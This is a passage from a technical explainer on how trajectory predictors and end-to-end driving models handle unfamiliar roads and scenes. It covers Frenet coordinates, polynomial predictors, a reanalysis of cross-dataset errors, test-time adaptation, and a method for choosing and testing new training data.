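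Removing too much detail hurts performance. With blocks of 5 × 5 cells, success fell to 40.9%, and Holtz and colleagues warn that their approach may not suit motorways, where a car has to detect things far away. The benefit was also much smaller on the real images in NAVSIM, where the full model scored 86.6 PDMS, compared with 85.9 without hiding cells and 85.6 without merging them. Perhaps CARLA's repetitive scenes encourage more shortcuts, or perhaps shortcuts are less likely to cause a crash in NAVSIM.

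An older remedy for trajectory predictors is to use Frenet coordinates, which describe positions relative to a lane's centre line. Ye and colleagues choose the centre line that best matches the vehicle's past position and the shape of its path.

This nearly closed the gap for the predictor HiVT, reducing its final error on unfamiliar roads from 1.384 m to 1.260 m, but it slightly raised the error on familiar roads, from 1.208 m to 1.237 m. The change therefore reduces the average error only if more than about 19% of scenes have unfamiliar road shapes. It does not help with unfamiliar obstacles, and the method may choose the wrong centre line at a fork.

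*SafeShift*, from the same year, also included a remedy for its high-risk scenes. Stoler and colleagues report that it reduced collisions in the predicted paths by 10% on average. This reduction is small compared with the effect of the split itself, which more than doubled collisions for both predictors discussed earlier.

### Polynomial paths and a misleading gap

A predictor can also represent movement with polynomials. For instance, a car's position under steady acceleration is

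s(t) = s<sub>0</sub> + vt + ½at²

so three numbers replace a long list of positions. Small measurement errors that make a recorded path jitter do not fit such a curve, which makes them harder for a model to learn.

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, tested a small predictor of this kind, EP-Q, on two datasets, Argoverse 2 and Waymo. When they trained it on Argoverse 2, its average error for a single predicted path was 0.022 m lower on Waymo than on Argoverse 2. When they trained it on Waymo, which had more than twice as many examples, its error was 0.643 m higher on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo. They had expected more data to improve robustness and called the result surprising.

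Their figures look different when arranged by test dataset. The errors below are in metres.

| Test scenes | Trained on Argoverse 2 | Trained on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.161 | 1.464 |
| Waymo | 1.139 | 0.821 |

Each column compares one model on two tests, which may differ in difficulty, whereas each row compares two models on the same test. Within rows, training on the other dataset rather than the one being tested raised the error by 26% on Argoverse 2 and 39% on Waymo. On this measure, the model with more data transferred better, and the large gap arose mainly because Argoverse 2 was the harder test.

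This supports one explanation Yao and colleagues suggest. To give both datasets the same format, they lengthened the observed history in Waymo from 1.1 to 5 seconds. Many difficult manoeuvres may then have fallen within the history, leaving an easier future to predict. They also suggest that Argoverse 2's noisier recordings play a part. The comparison by rows is also imperfect, because the two home-trained models had different amounts of training data.

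The benefit of polynomials also depends on how one measures it. When EP-Q and QCNet, a much larger predictor that uses lists of positions, were trained on Waymo and predicted six paths, EP-Q's final error rose by 0.394 m on Argoverse 2 and QCNet's by 0.516 m. But QCNet's error was lower on Waymo, so their final errors on Argoverse 2 were almost equal, at 1.196 m for EP-Q and 1.212 m for QCNet. EP-Q had a clearer advantage in average error along the path, at 0.611 m against 0.695 m. QCNet was at a disadvantage because memory limits had forced the researchers to remove some road users and parts of the map from its input.

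### Adapting to a new city

Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting a model while it is in use, without human labels for the new scenes. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* applied it to the Boston-trained SparseDrive. In Singapore, the model's displacement error fell from 1.06–1.32 m to 0.90–1.25 m, compared with 0.61 m in Boston.

The lowest error after adaptation is still almost 50% above the error in Boston. Part of that difference may be due to harder traffic in Singapore, so the error of a SparseDrive model trained there would be a better target than the Boston error. These errors come from recorded drives, so they do not show whether an adapted car would crash less.

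Adaptation can be risky when the model learns from its own outputs. If it confidently chooses the wrong lane, more training on that choice will strengthen the mistake. Before letting the adapted model drive, a developer should therefore compare it with a saved copy of the original on the same scenes.

### Filling a sparse region

To choose new training data using distance, a developer can start by looking for regions of the embedding that cars visit often but the training data barely cover. One way is to pool equal numbers of training scenes and recent queries from the road, keeping only one frame from each event, and find the 50 nearest neighbours of each recent query in the pool. If 46 are recent queries and 4 are training scenes, training coverage there is about 9% of what it would be if it matched the cars' exposure.

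Adding training data to a sparse region is worthwhile only if the model fails there. The invented example below combines how often cars encounter each kind of scene with how often the model fails in it.

| Region | Encounters per 100,000 queries | Failure rate (%) | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar buildings | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy rain | 2,000 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Blocked road | 20 | 40 | 8 |

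Blocked roads cause the most failures despite being the rarest of the three, and weighting by likely harm could raise their priority further. A developer who considered only the number of unfamiliar queries would collect pictures of buildings instead. Scenes with missing cues need a separate search through edited examples, because they may lie in a dense part of the embedding.

The next step is to record or simulate scenes for the chosen region. The new data should vary any cue that might become a shortcut. For blocked roads, it should include different obstacles, with and without warning signs or flashing lights, and similar obstacles beside the road, where the right action is to drive on. If a program supplies the actions for the model to learn, the developer should test them in simulation first, since nearly a third of the plans that one such program, PDM-Lite, made just before a collision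 would not have prevented it.

The developer then trains two versions of the model, one with the chosen scenes and one with the same number of randomly selected new scenes. Without the second version, the developer can't tell whether the choice of scenes helped or whether any extra data would have done as well. Each version needs several training runs.

Both versions should take four closed-loop tests:

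- ordinary scenes, to check that the model hasn't become worse at them
- new examples from the filled region, in places that the added data do not include
- harmless scenes that resemble the added ones, to catch unnecessary braking or swerving
- scenario types that played no part in choosing the data.

If the model trained with the chosen scenes improves only in the region they filled, they probably supplied missing coverage. If it also improves on scenario types that received no new scenes, it may have learned a more general response, such as stopping whenever something blocks the way. If it starts stopping for obstacles beside the road, it has probably learned a new shortcut.

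The last test loses its value once the developer uses its results to choose more data, just as the *Fail2Drive* scores in *ROSE-Drive* became harder to interpret after its developers used those routes to revise their program. Each new round of data collection therefore needs some unused scenario types for testing. A shorter distance to the training data cannot replace these tests, because adding new scenes to the training set immediately shortens the distance to the region they fill, even if the model has learned nothing from them.
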